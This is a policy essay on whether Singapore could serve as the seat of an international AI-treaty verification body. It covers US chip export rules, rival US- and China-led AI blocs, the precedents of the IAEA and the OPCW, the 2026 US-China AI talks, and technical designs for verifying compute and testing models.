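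Even a complete list of the chips in Singapore would not identify their users. "Knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question," Helberg said, quoted in The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*, because somebody on the other side of the world may be using it. An inspector can count servers in an afternoon, but finding out who rented them, for how long and for whose benefit would require contracts, ownership records and computer logs, which are commercial secrets of the data centre and its clients. Checking compliance with an AI agreement that limited the training of powerful models would require much the same records. The attestation chips that researchers discussed in Singapore are meant to reduce how much of this information an inspector has to see, but they are not ready.

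### Neutral ground for AI companies

Many AI companies have come to Singapore because they thought it would keep them out of the quarrel between Washington and Beijing. OpenAI opened an applied AI laboratory there in May 2026, Google DeepMind also set one up, and Tencent has expanded its presence. In October Anthropic opened an office and signed a memorandum with the government on technical exchanges with Singapore's AI safety and security institutions, according to Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. The memorandum gives Singapore's testers direct contact with a leading American developer, though Chinese developers would want the same before calling the testers neutral.

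Kerry Goh, who runs the investment firm Kamet Capital, advised two former Alibaba executives to set up their AI video company in Singapore. He told Reuters (republished by AsiaOne) that a start-up with its intellectual property in Singapore gives foreign clients "a lot of comfort", because neither China nor the United States controls it.

Manus, an AI start-up from China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025 and agreed in December to sell itself to Meta for US$2 billion. In April 2026 China ordered the companies to unwind the sale. In *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*, Ang (2026) concluded that Manus's continuing presence in China was enough for Beijing to claim jurisdiction. The Washington Post reported that China also told MiroMind, another start-up that had left the country, not to send talent abroad.

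The American rule similarly depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company is, regardless of where the customer is registered. Both powers therefore disregard a Singapore address when they care enough about the technology. Tan Yinglan, a venture capitalist, told Reuters that a Chinese founder could make the move work only with a different passport and with engineers, revenue, data and headquarters all outside China.

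Before the November rule, the political scientist Chong Ja Ian warned that one or both governments might see Singapore as a "grey space for technology transfers" and restrict it. The United States then imposed restrictions over chips, though his warning was mainly about the movement of staff.

Companies that came to Singapore to escape government interference may not welcome inspectors invited by its government. Singapore can reasonably reply that honest companies gain from the checks, because without them Washington might cut off everyone's chips. That is probably true of OpenAI and of a local cloud firm with no Chinese clients, but it offers little reassurance to a Chinese company that came partly to rent chips it could not buy at home.

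### Pax Silica and WAICO

Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains launched in December 2025. The group covers minerals, energy, chip manufacturing and data centres. By September 2026 it had 24 members, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and the Philippines. Singapore said it joined for the investment and collaboration opportunities.

Singapore joined the American group early, but this did not exempt it from the November rule or give it easier access to chips. Washington grouped it with Malaysia and Indonesia, which had both joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the China-led body founded in July 2026.

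China has also invited Singapore to join WAICO. Teo told parliament on 9 September that the government was considering the invitation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* (2026). She said one-to-one comparisons between the two groupings were "less meaningful" than Singapore's overall relations with each partner. Singapore holds regular talks on digital matters with both powers.

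That position may become harder to keep. Reuters reported in August that the United States was preparing to tell a dozen countries that joining WAICO would exclude them from Pax Silica. The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese officials had lobbied South-East Asian governments heavily and offered them "exclusive privileges". If both reports are right, joining WAICO could hurt Singaporean companies' chances of getting American chips, while refusing just after inviting American inspectors would strengthen the impression that Singapore had chosen a side.

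China has kept working with the region on AI. On the day Wong offered the checks, he also said that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had agreed to China's proposal to make 2027 a year of ASEAN-China cooperation on AI. He mentioned self-driving vehicles and factory automation as possible projects. These subjects are useful and politically safe, so the agreement doesn't show what Beijing thinks of American officials inspecting data centres in Singapore. Chinese technology companies have the most to lose from the rule. They had rented computing power in the region, which most people understood to be legal.

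### Two readings of Singapore's offer

Singapore's supporters can point to several steps that an AI agreement would need and that nobody asked Singapore to take for the Trump–Kim summit. In June 2025, months before Megaspeed attracted much public attention, the government let foreign officials examine a private company's AI hardware, documents and use of chips. It says it tracks the advanced chips that Singapore companies and data centres use, which would give inspectors something to check. It has also investigated companies under its own law and is reviewing its regulations.

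Critics can reply that all the checks were one-sided. American officials came to find out whether Chinese companies were using American chips, under rules that exempt American-owned data centres from the licence requirement. There is no public sign that China has asked to inspect an American company's servers in Singapore or that Singapore would agree. Beijing's protest after Hong Kong seized Singapore's Terrex army vehicles in 2016 shows that it notices which side Singapore's security arrangements favour.

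Both sides describe the same facts fairly, but they disagree about how much those facts show about Singapore's conduct under a treaty. Singapore would probably be willing to admit treaty inspectors, because it has already accepted the intrusion and the awkwardness with its own companies. The evidence for its impartiality is much weaker. Singapore depends on American chips and goodwill, and BIS will weigh its cooperation when deciding on licences, so a Chinese negotiator could explain the offer entirely by self-interest.

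Singapore can partly defend itself against the criticism that it is one-sided. It refused to enforce American controls itself, complained publicly about American agencies, and did not turn down WAICO to please Washington. The one-sidedness is also not entirely Singapore's doing, since American companies design most of the chips in question and any country that imported them in large numbers would face similar demands. Singapore could answer part of the criticism by publishing the terms of the American checks. If the terms were narrow and allowed an international body to do the same work, China would have more than Wong's assurances to judge by.

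The rule itself creates a harder problem for an AI body in Singapore. An international testing laboratory has no American parent company, so under the rule its suppliers would need a licence for advanced chips, and BIS would judge the application partly on American national security. If the laboratory then used a lot of computing power to test a model for a Chinese company, it might also come under the limit on providing power "to or for" such companies. Washington could write an exemption into the agreement if it were willing. A laboratory in Austria or Switzerland would face the same limit on Chinese clients, which applies worldwide, but neither country is on the list of five.

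## How other seats were chosen, and where AI talks take place now

Vienna and Geneva are the obvious European alternatives to Singapore. They competed to host the IAEA in the 1950s, and Vienna won. In 1992 both cities competed to host the OPCW and lost to The Hague. In both cases governments were choosing a home for inspectors, so these contests are a better guide than Singapore's summits to what an AI verification body would need.

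### Vienna and the nuclear agency

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, wanted the IAEA's headquarters in the United States, with Geneva as its second choice. Geneva's supporters pointed to its technical facilities. But Austria campaigned hard for Vienna, and American diplomats concluded that they had good political reasons to support Vienna and that opposing it would probably fail.

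The political case for Austria rested on the settlement of 1955. American, British, French and Soviet troops had occupied the country since the end of the Second World War, and the four powers agreed to withdraw them in a treaty signed that May. In October the Austrian parliament passed a constitutional law declaring permanent neutrality and ruling out military alliances and foreign bases. The Soviet Union had made neutrality a condition of withdrawing its troops, so it could hardly call Austria an American outpost. The Americans regarded Austria as a Western democracy outside NATO.

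University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA*, which describes a research project on why Vienna was chosen as the agency's seat and who supported it, calls the subject under-examined. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich found in *The Cold War, the developing world* that in the wider negotiations the Americans and Soviets at times understood each other very well, while the countries that produced uranium often quarrelled with those that hoped to receive nuclear technology. The members of an AI body could divide in a similar way, between countries that have advanced chips and countries that want them.

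Austria also had little at stake in the agency's work. It has never had nuclear weapons and produces no nuclear power, as the University of Vienna's *Austria and the IAEA* notes. Austrians voted in 1978 not to open the one nuclear power station they had built. Austrian officials have therefore seldom had to defend a large domestic industry against the agency's inspectors. Singapore would be in a more awkward position because it is courting AI companies.

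The agency spent its early years in the Grand Hotel on Vienna's Ringstrasse. In early 1967, Austria offered it and a UN industrial agency a permanent site of 160,000 square metres by the Danube, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Permanent Headquarters in the Donaupark*. The buildings opened in 1979, 22 years after the agency came to Vienna, and Austria charged a nominal rent for them. The UN then moved other units there from New York and Geneva to fill the space, according to the United Nations Office at Vienna's *History of the Vienna International Centre*.

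The nuclear powers soon wanted to use Vienna again. In July 1959 Soviet, American and British diplomats together asked Austria whether it would host a planned organisation to police a ban on nuclear tests, and Austria agreed, according to N.Z. Press Association's *A-TEST BAN BODY*. The joint request was a strong sign that rival powers trusted Austria as a host. But the three governments never agreed on inspections, and their partial test ban of 1963 created no organisation. Vienna did not get a test-ban body until 1997, when it became home to the preparatory commission for a wider treaty that has still not come into force.

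### The Hague and the chemical weapons inspectors

Diplomats negotiated the chemical weapons ban in Geneva and finished it in 1992. Hosting the talks gave Geneva an advantage as a seat, as did Vienna's role as home to the IAEA's inspectors, but the Dutch government lobbied for The Hague and won. The negotiators wrote the choice into the treaty, so every state that joined accepted the seat along with the rest of the text.

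The Hague already hosted the International Court of Justice, and TNO, a Dutch research organisation, ran a chemical defence laboratory in neighbouring Rijswijk, where the OPCW later put its own laboratory and equipment store. Inspectors who collect toxic samples need specialists and safe buildings nearby, and The Hague already had a base for providing both.

The Netherlands was not neutral, however, having been a member of NATO since the alliance began in 1949. Russia still accepted The Hague, although it had the largest stockpile for the OPCW to inspect, about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The timing probably explains much of this, and Moscow would very likely have refused ten years earlier. The Soviet Union had collapsed in December 1991, the new Russian government wanted good relations with the West, and the United States had to destroy some 28,000 tonnes of its own chemical weapons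 under the same rules.

The choices of Vienna and The Hague suggest that formal neutrality matters less than whether the more suspicious power is comfortable with the host when the choice is made. That is encouraging for Singapore, which, like the Netherlands, is not legally neutral. But a seat can long outlast good relations between the host and that power. Russia's relations with the Netherlands had collapsed within 25 years, and the OPCW was still in The Hague.

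### The Russian operation of April 2018

In spring 2018 the OPCW was working on two cases that could embarrass Moscow. Its experts were identifying the nerve agent that had poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England, in March. The OPCW was also preparing to investigate a suspected chemical attack on 7 April in Douma, which Western governments blamed on Russia's ally, the Syrian government.

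Four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew to Amsterdam on 10 April with diplomatic passports. They hired a car and, on 13 April, parked it at a hotel beside the OPCW's headquarters. The boot contained an antenna and other equipment for breaking into the organisation's Wi-Fi network. Dutch military intelligence, with British help, stopped the operation before the officers got into the network. The Dutch kept the equipment and put the men on a flight to Moscow the same day.

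The Dutch government said nothing publicly for almost six months. On 4 October its defence minister and the head of military intelligence named the four men and showed photographs of their passports and equipment. The government also summoned Russia's ambassador. The United States charged the four men and three other GRU officers the same day. Russia denied wrongdoing and called the visit a routine trip.

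The Dutch headquarters agreement protects the OPCW's buildings, archives and computer data, but the Russians could operate from a public car park, where the OPCW's guards had no authority. Protecting an inspection body therefore takes a counter-intelligence service that watches the neighbourhood, the airport and the hotels, which is a much larger job than posting police at the gate. The host may also need help abroad. The four men had train tickets to Switzerland, where the Dutch believed they meant to target the laboratory at Spiez, which analyses samples for the OPCW. Swiss intelligence had worked with the Dutch and British to prevent this.

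The Dutch responded well, but their circumstances were fairly easy because Russia was already an adversary and the Netherlands could rely on its allies. A host would find it much harder to act if a friendly country were spying. In December 2004 *The Washington Post* reported that the Bush administration had intercepted dozens of phone calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, and Iranian diplomats, and was looking for material to use against him. Nobody has shown publicly where the interception took place, and Austria is not known to have expelled anyone over it.

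Pressure on an inspection body can also be open. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani of Brazil, and the members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation. As host, the Netherlands could not have stopped the dismissal, because members are entitled to vote.

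Singapore has acted against people it linked to foreign governments on both sides. In 1988 it made the United States withdraw a diplomat, Hank Hendrickson, whom it accused of encouraging opposition politicians. In 2017 it expelled Huang Jing, a Chinese-born American academic, for working with a foreign country's intelligence agents to influence Singapore's policy. It did not name the country, but most observers assumed it was China.

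Both cases concerned Singapore's own politics, which it guards closely, so they do not prove that it would take the same risk for an international body's inspectors. Its discretion in 2017 could also be a problem, because a body whose network has been attacked needs to tell its members who did it, even if expelling a spy quietly protects the host's trade. A headquarters agreement could require the host at least to tell the head of the organisation who was responsible.

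### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to them in California. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. The talks did not resume until Donald Trump's second term, and all the meetings of 2026 have been in American and Chinese cities.

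| Date | Place | Who met | Stated result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Officials | No joint statement |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi | Plan for a government dialogue on AI |
| 20 September 2026 | New York | Cabinet-level trade negotiators | Talks on AI, without details |
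| 24–26 September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Spoken understanding on military AI |

A few days after the Beijing summit, China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan for a dialogue, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. The talks were to cover the risks of powerful models and tensions from the two countries' competition, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In New York, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, for economic and trade consultations that included AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Because the same officials were handling tariffs and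 AI risk, a trade dispute could easily interrupt both sets of talks.

The Washington summit produced the most definite commitments. The White House said the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI) that would next meet by November. It said they would also open a channel for reporting incidents, but *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not explain what would count as an incident. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that both governments announced the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

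On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). That would be a useful start on common tests, but the two sides could exchange methods without showing each other their models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

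Trump and Xi then talked for an hour in Shenzhen, three days after Washington announced its new chip rule. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides had by then agreed only in principle to explore a way of notifying each other of incidents. That is a weaker commitment than the White House described in September, and it is unclear whether specialists held the exchange due by November. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that the test was whether the leaders' agreements could become working arrangements.

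Bessent presented an agreement on military AI as a major achievement of the Shenzhen summit. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. Both governments included the 2024 wording in their public accounts, but the new understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In China's account, Xi called for AI always to remain under human control, with no mention of military decisions (Global Times (2026)).

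The American position on regulation is also unclear. Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted rules for AI, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But he has also said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology. At the start of December, the two leaders still expected to meet again mid-month at the G20 summit in Miami.

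Nothing agreed so far would need a third country's help. An incident channel needs a telephone line, staff at each end and a shared definition of an incident, all of which the two governments can provide from their capitals.

### The UN in Geneva and WAICO in Shanghai

Other countries have two main places to discuss AI governance, and neither is in Singapore. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with all 193 member states, companies, academics and campaigners invited. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes plenary sessions on subjects including safety, human rights and the gap between rich and poor countries. A UN scientific panel presented its first report, which deliberately made no policy recommendations.

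The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and has no power over its members. Its next session is in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised any later ones. In preparatory consultations, governments ranked building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A verification body would have to take this into account, as the IAEA did when it combined inspections with technical help for members that wanted nuclear power.

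The United States sent a White House adviser to Geneva and took part at working level. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, wrote in September that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The administration evidently prefers to deal with China directly, and it would raise the same objection to a permanent international inspectorate wherever that body was based.

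China has put its effort into WAICO, an organisation that Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. A year later, at the city's World AI Conference, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, Tanner and colleagues write. Asia Times (2026) mentions China's new AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the global South, so the figure of 29 may include China. Chinese officials present WAICO as a platform for countries to work together on innovation. Before the signing, they described the Shanghai headquarters as tentative, but no serious rival city emerged.

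WAICO therefore differs from the IAEA and the OPCW. One great power, China, proposed and hosts it, and it has no known role in inspecting its members' models or data centres. The United States is not a member. A body in Shanghai could coordinate training and technical standards among its members, but the United States would hardly let it judge whether American companies were breaking an agreement, and China would object just as strongly to a body in California.

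China might still ask why an AI agreement needs a new seat when WAICO already exists. Any other host would have to offer both Washington and Beijing something that Shanghai can offer only to Beijing. Singapore's chances of being chosen will therefore depend partly on how it answers its invitation to join WAICO.

### Whether two powers need a third country

The US-China summits of 2026 were not on neutral ground, partly because of the calendar. China hosted APEC that year and the United States hosted the G20, and each promised to support the other as host, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Those meetings gave Trump and Xi a reason to visit each other's countries that they will not have in 2027, when Vietnam hosts APEC and Britain hosts the G20, so Washington and Beijing may still need neutral ground.

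That changed in 2025, when the United States and China were fighting a tariff war. Their negotiators met in Geneva that May and produced a joint statement (White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025)). They then met in London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur before Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October. Neither side wanted to be seen travelling to the other's capital to ask for a truce. Third countries were useful when relations were bad, but because the negotiators changed cities each round, no host became indispensable. Singapore hosted none of the five rounds, despite its good relations with both countries.

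Washington and Moscow were able to verify arms agreements with very little help from a third country. In 1987 they agreed to open a centre in each capital for exchanging notifications about missile launches and other matters. Under their treaty of the same year on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors outside a plant in Utah. The commission that settled disputes over the treaty met in Geneva, where the Swiss provided the meeting place.

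A US–China agreement on AI could follow the same pattern. According to the UN panel's report, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, so a deal between them would cover most of the relevant computing power at present. They could exchange inspectors and notifications directly, and would need a third country only to host a commission that met a few times a year. Singapore could host it now, as could a dozen other cities.

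The case for a permanent seat is stronger if other countries join. Britain, France, Japan or the Gulf states would be reluctant to accept the word of two rivals about each other's data centres, or to let American and Chinese inspectors into their own. They would want staff who answered to all the members and worked from an office that belonged to none of the leading powers. The IAEA and OPCW both serve large memberships, which explains their existence better than any inability of the great powers to visit each other.

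Even a deal between only the United States and China might need a third country for trials. The two have little experience of inspecting each other, so their engineers could test inspection equipment on neutral ground before either side let the other into a working data centre. Switzerland and Singapore could host these trials, though trials in Singapore would need American licences for advanced chips.

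### What Geneva offers

Geneva's main advantage is that more than 170 states keep permanent missions to the UN there, many with diplomats who specialise in disarmament. Delegations can therefore hold a long series of meetings without flying everyone in each time, and small states can follow talks they could not afford to attend elsewhere. Singapore has many embassies, but their staff mostly deal with trade and relations with Singapore.

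The technical bodies ISO, WIPO and the UN's telecommunications agency are also based in Geneva. At the agency's AI summit in July 2026, a Chinese research institute proposed that organisations around the world pool their resources for evaluating AI models, according to Tanner and colleagues. The institute also took part in Singapore's Exchange, so its staff have worked on testing in both cities.

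Swiss neutrality rests on law and long practice, and the European powers recognised it in 1815. But Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022, and Moscow said it no longer considered the Swiss neutral. Later that year the United States and Russia planned to hold the next meeting of their nuclear treaty commission in Cairo instead of Geneva, where it normally met, and Russia then postponed it. Singapore also imposed sanctions on Russia, so it has no advantage in that respect. It has closer ties with China than Switzerland has, and it shares Beijing's time zone, but it is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington. Geneva is six hours ahead of Washington and six or seven behind Beijing, so delegates there can speak to either capital during its working day.

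Geneva's association with the UN could count against it in Washington, given Kratsios's hostility to global governance. American officials have been willing to negotiate with China there, but they might resist a permanent AI body that looked like another UN agency. Singapore could offer a seat without that association, but it would still have to build up a community of resident diplomats and specialists like Geneva's, which took most of a century to develop.

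## What an AI agreement would ask of its host

Since 2024, researchers have published several designs for checking whether countries keep to an AI agreement. The researchers describe the chips, cables and inspectors in detail but pay little attention to where the organisation doing the checking would be based. None of the designs appears to propose Singapore, or any other city, as a seat. Anyone judging Singapore's chances has to infer a host's duties from the jobs the designs describe.

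### What the designs propose

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest design, a draft treaty of 15 articles. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern by consensus. Under it, a technical body would keep registers, coordinate inspections and test models, and either power could veto the technical body's decisions.

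The articles do not specify a headquarters. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. A milder treaty would need fewer inspectors and tests but similar kinds of work.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier review from the same institute, considers how the American and Chinese governments could check each other. One option is a "mutually trusted data center", which both sides believe is secure enough to handle their secrets. The review does not settle where to build it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to detect cheating: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.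 The verifier could be a government or a third party, and the paper leaves open which organisations should do the work.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) relies on a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip to report or restrict what the chip does. An international body would set the standard for these processors, oversee their production and keep a registry of chip factories, chips and data centres. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) combines similar hardware with a multilateral body that would audit contested cases, much as the IAEA does.

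Some proposals need less of an institution. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses the Financial Action Task Force as a model. Its members agree on common standards against money laundering and review each other's compliance without a formal treaty. The task force has a small secretariat in Paris, and a Singaporean official was its president from 2022 to 2024. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look at checks that BIS, exporters or accredited auditors could start carrying out within about a year. They think these methods could later help monitor international agreements, but their starting point is American export control.

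### Why the inspectors would work elsewhere

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips running for months, so inspectors have to go to the chips. Under the draft treaty, states would accept continuous checks at every declared data centre, using inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors could not take away data or storage devices.

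Much of the daily work would therefore take place in the United States and China, which have most of the relevant computing power. The seat would mainly be an office, a laboratory and an archive.

### What each function needs

The draft provides for a review conference every three years, which Singapore could host as easily as it hosts the Shangri-La Dialogue. The Executive Council would have to work much faster to meet its deadlines.

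| Event under the draft treaty | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Declare all large groups of AI chips | 120 days after the treaty takes effect |
| Update the register of chips | Every 90 days |
| Give notice of a planned chip transfer | At least 14 days before |
| Reply to another member's concern | Acknowledge within 36 hours, explain within 5 days |
| Admit inspectors to a suspected site | 24 hours after the Council's decision |
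| Withdraw from the treaty | 12 months' notice |

A council working to these deadlines would need American and Chinese representatives always on call. They could live in Singapore, with secure lines home, or the two governments could confer between their capitals. The Council may therefore not need a host, though the review conference still needs a venue.

**Secretariat and incident reports.** The register would give the location, type and number of chips in every group more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about US$500,000 in 2025. The draft also allows members, as a last resort, to attack AI hardware that threatens to produce a superintelligence. The register could therefore be used as a list of targets, and the host would need to protect it far better than anyone protects the APEC Secretariat's files.

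Incident reports are less sensitive. Scher and Thiergart suggest shared channels, possibly anonymous, for reporting model misuse and cybersecurity breaches. The United States and China are already discussing a channel of their own, so a common secretariat would mainly bring in other countries.

Singapore would find it harder to protect whistleblowers. The draft treaty would require members to offer them and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, but Singapore has not joined the 1951 Refugee Convention and does not accept refugees. It would have to change that policy or arrange safe passage to another member, perhaps while Beijing or Washington was demanding the person's return. Singapore is better suited to hosting interviews. Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to question AI staff in neutral settings with guarantees of safety, and Chinese and American citizens can both enter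 Singapore for short visits without a visa.

**A laboratory.** A body that tests models needs secure rooms, a reliable power supply, imported chips and a host whose police and intelligence service can keep spies away. Chips might be easier to test than models. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, and imaging some of them in great detail. If a manufacturer had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, a sample of that size would have about a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. Members could publish the design of the security processor, so a thief would gain much less from a stolen sample than from a stolen model. The laboratory could recruit engineers from Singapore's large semiconductor industry.

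**An inspectorate.** A non-stop flight from Singapore to New York takes more than 18 hours, which leaves little of the 24-hour deadline. A body based in Singapore would also have to station inspectors in North America, as the IAEA keeps regional offices in Toronto and Tokyo. It would employ and train its inspectors and store their equipment in Singapore. The host's main obligation, like that of the Netherlands, would be to let them move freely.

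**Storage of evidence.** The draft treaty would require a state to give the technical body copies of a monitored model on request, including the finished version. An archive of these copies would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a system that would be much easier to guard. A device on the cables into and out of a data centre would compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the data centre's owner would keep the data. Later the verifier could pick records at random and require the owner to produce them for checking in a separate secure facility.

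If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96 per cent chance of catching an owner who misreports one record in 1,000, however many records there are. The method depends on the owner keeping the data, but Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

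An archive of hashes would contain little that a thief could use, and the body could keep copies in several countries. Singapore could host one with protections similar to those it already gives INTERPOL.

In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues mention a much riskier role. Members could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the treaty. The host would then have to act against the United States or China at a very dangerous time, and nothing in Singapore's record suggests it would want this role.

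### Two models at one test site

Suppose an American company and a Chinese company each had to send a model to a treaty laboratory in Singapore. If each model had a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, its weights would fill 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips could hold one model, and a few dozen could test it at a reasonable speed.

The companies would send encrypted copies of their model weights after their governments agreed to the export. Each company would release its decryption key only when the laboratory's chips proved that they were running code both sides had approved. The code would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that hides the data from whoever operates the machine.

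The laboratory would also need proof that it had the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a hash of the weights and code taken at the test with one taken where the company trains or uses the model. Someone would therefore have to take reliable hashes in both the United States and China. Without inspectors or trusted equipment in those countries, a company could send Singapore a harmless substitute.

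China would have reason to distrust Nvidia chips, and the United States to distrust Huawei's. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, Nvidia's protected environment worked on only one H100 at a time and was not designed to withstand advanced physical attacks. Aarne and Petrie describe a possible solution in which each bloc would make its own security processor, and the machine would lock if the two processors gave different results. They leave the engineering details unsettled, and both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors.

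The American rule of November 2026 would first cause trouble here, because the laboratory would need a US licence even for a few dozen Nvidia chips. The rule's limit of roughly 750 H100s for Chinese clients would matter less, since ordinary tests would probably stay below it. A large experiment might exceed it, for example one that retrained the Chinese model to see whether a malicious user could make it more dangerous. Buying Huawei chips instead might not solve the problem, since BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could itself break American rules.

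Under the draft treaty, the technical body's officials would run the tests. For chip factories, Aarne and Petrie suggest always having a representative of each major bloc on site and checking staff for links to intelligence agencies. The laboratory could adopt the same rule, with engineers from other countries operating the machines and an American and a Chinese observer in the room.

Singaporeans would be the easiest engineers to hire, but hiring too many would make the laboratory look like a Singaporean government agency. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, so a Chinese observer or a Singaporean engineer might need American permission to see parts of the American model's software.

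**Theft.** All 1,000 gigabytes would fit on one portable drive, so searching people at the door would matter as much as encryption. The laboratory could also limit its outgoing connection to 10 kilobytes a second, which is ample for a written report but would make sending out one model take more than three years. The limit would not stop an insider with a drive, or someone recording the equipment's signals from the next building. Cankaya and colleagues do not include physical monitoring of the verification site in their design. Much of that work would fall to Singapore's security services, which would have to watch American visitors as closely as Chinese ones.

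If the tests found that the Chinese model gave dangerous help with biological weapons, Article XIII of the draft would let the technical body give members a summary but would bar them from access to models they had not trained. Article X, however, requires the body to pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Read literally, that would include the full test results and perhaps the copies of the models. Negotiators would have to remove this contradiction before either company sent anything.

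They would also have to decide who could stop publication. The draft lets the body's director-general release details if doing so may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction, but either power could veto this. A better rule might give each developer its own full results and send all members a short finding, in a form agreed beforehand, on a date that neither power could change.

Even if a headquarters agreement kept Singapore's police out of the building, the government would still control the streets, the electricity supply and the entry of visitors, so it could disrupt the tests without entering.

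Singapore's offer to help with American checks on chips creates a further conflict. If BIS made a licence for the laboratory conditional on inspections, American officials could demand entry to a building that held a Chinese model. The laboratory might lose its chips if they were refused entry, but China would probably stop participating if they were let in. An American exemption would therefore have to cover inspections as well as the purchase of the chips, and last as long as the treaty.

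The draft also allows the technical body to run its tests at the monitored data centres where the weights already are, which would avoid much of this trouble. A laboratory in Singapore could then compare test methods, train inspectors and practise on models that anyone can download, which is close to what Singapore's testing programmes already do. This work would be useful but far less central to the treaty.

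### If the two powers check each other

Washington and Beijing might not trust a common body with any of this. Even under the draft treaty, each would run its own verification effort using its intelligence agencies, and the common body would supply them with information. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent by posting inspectors at each other's missile plants. The inspectors could weigh the vehicles that came out, and in some cases X-ray them, without going inside. Washington and Moscow also carried out hundreds of inspections in the first years of the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms.

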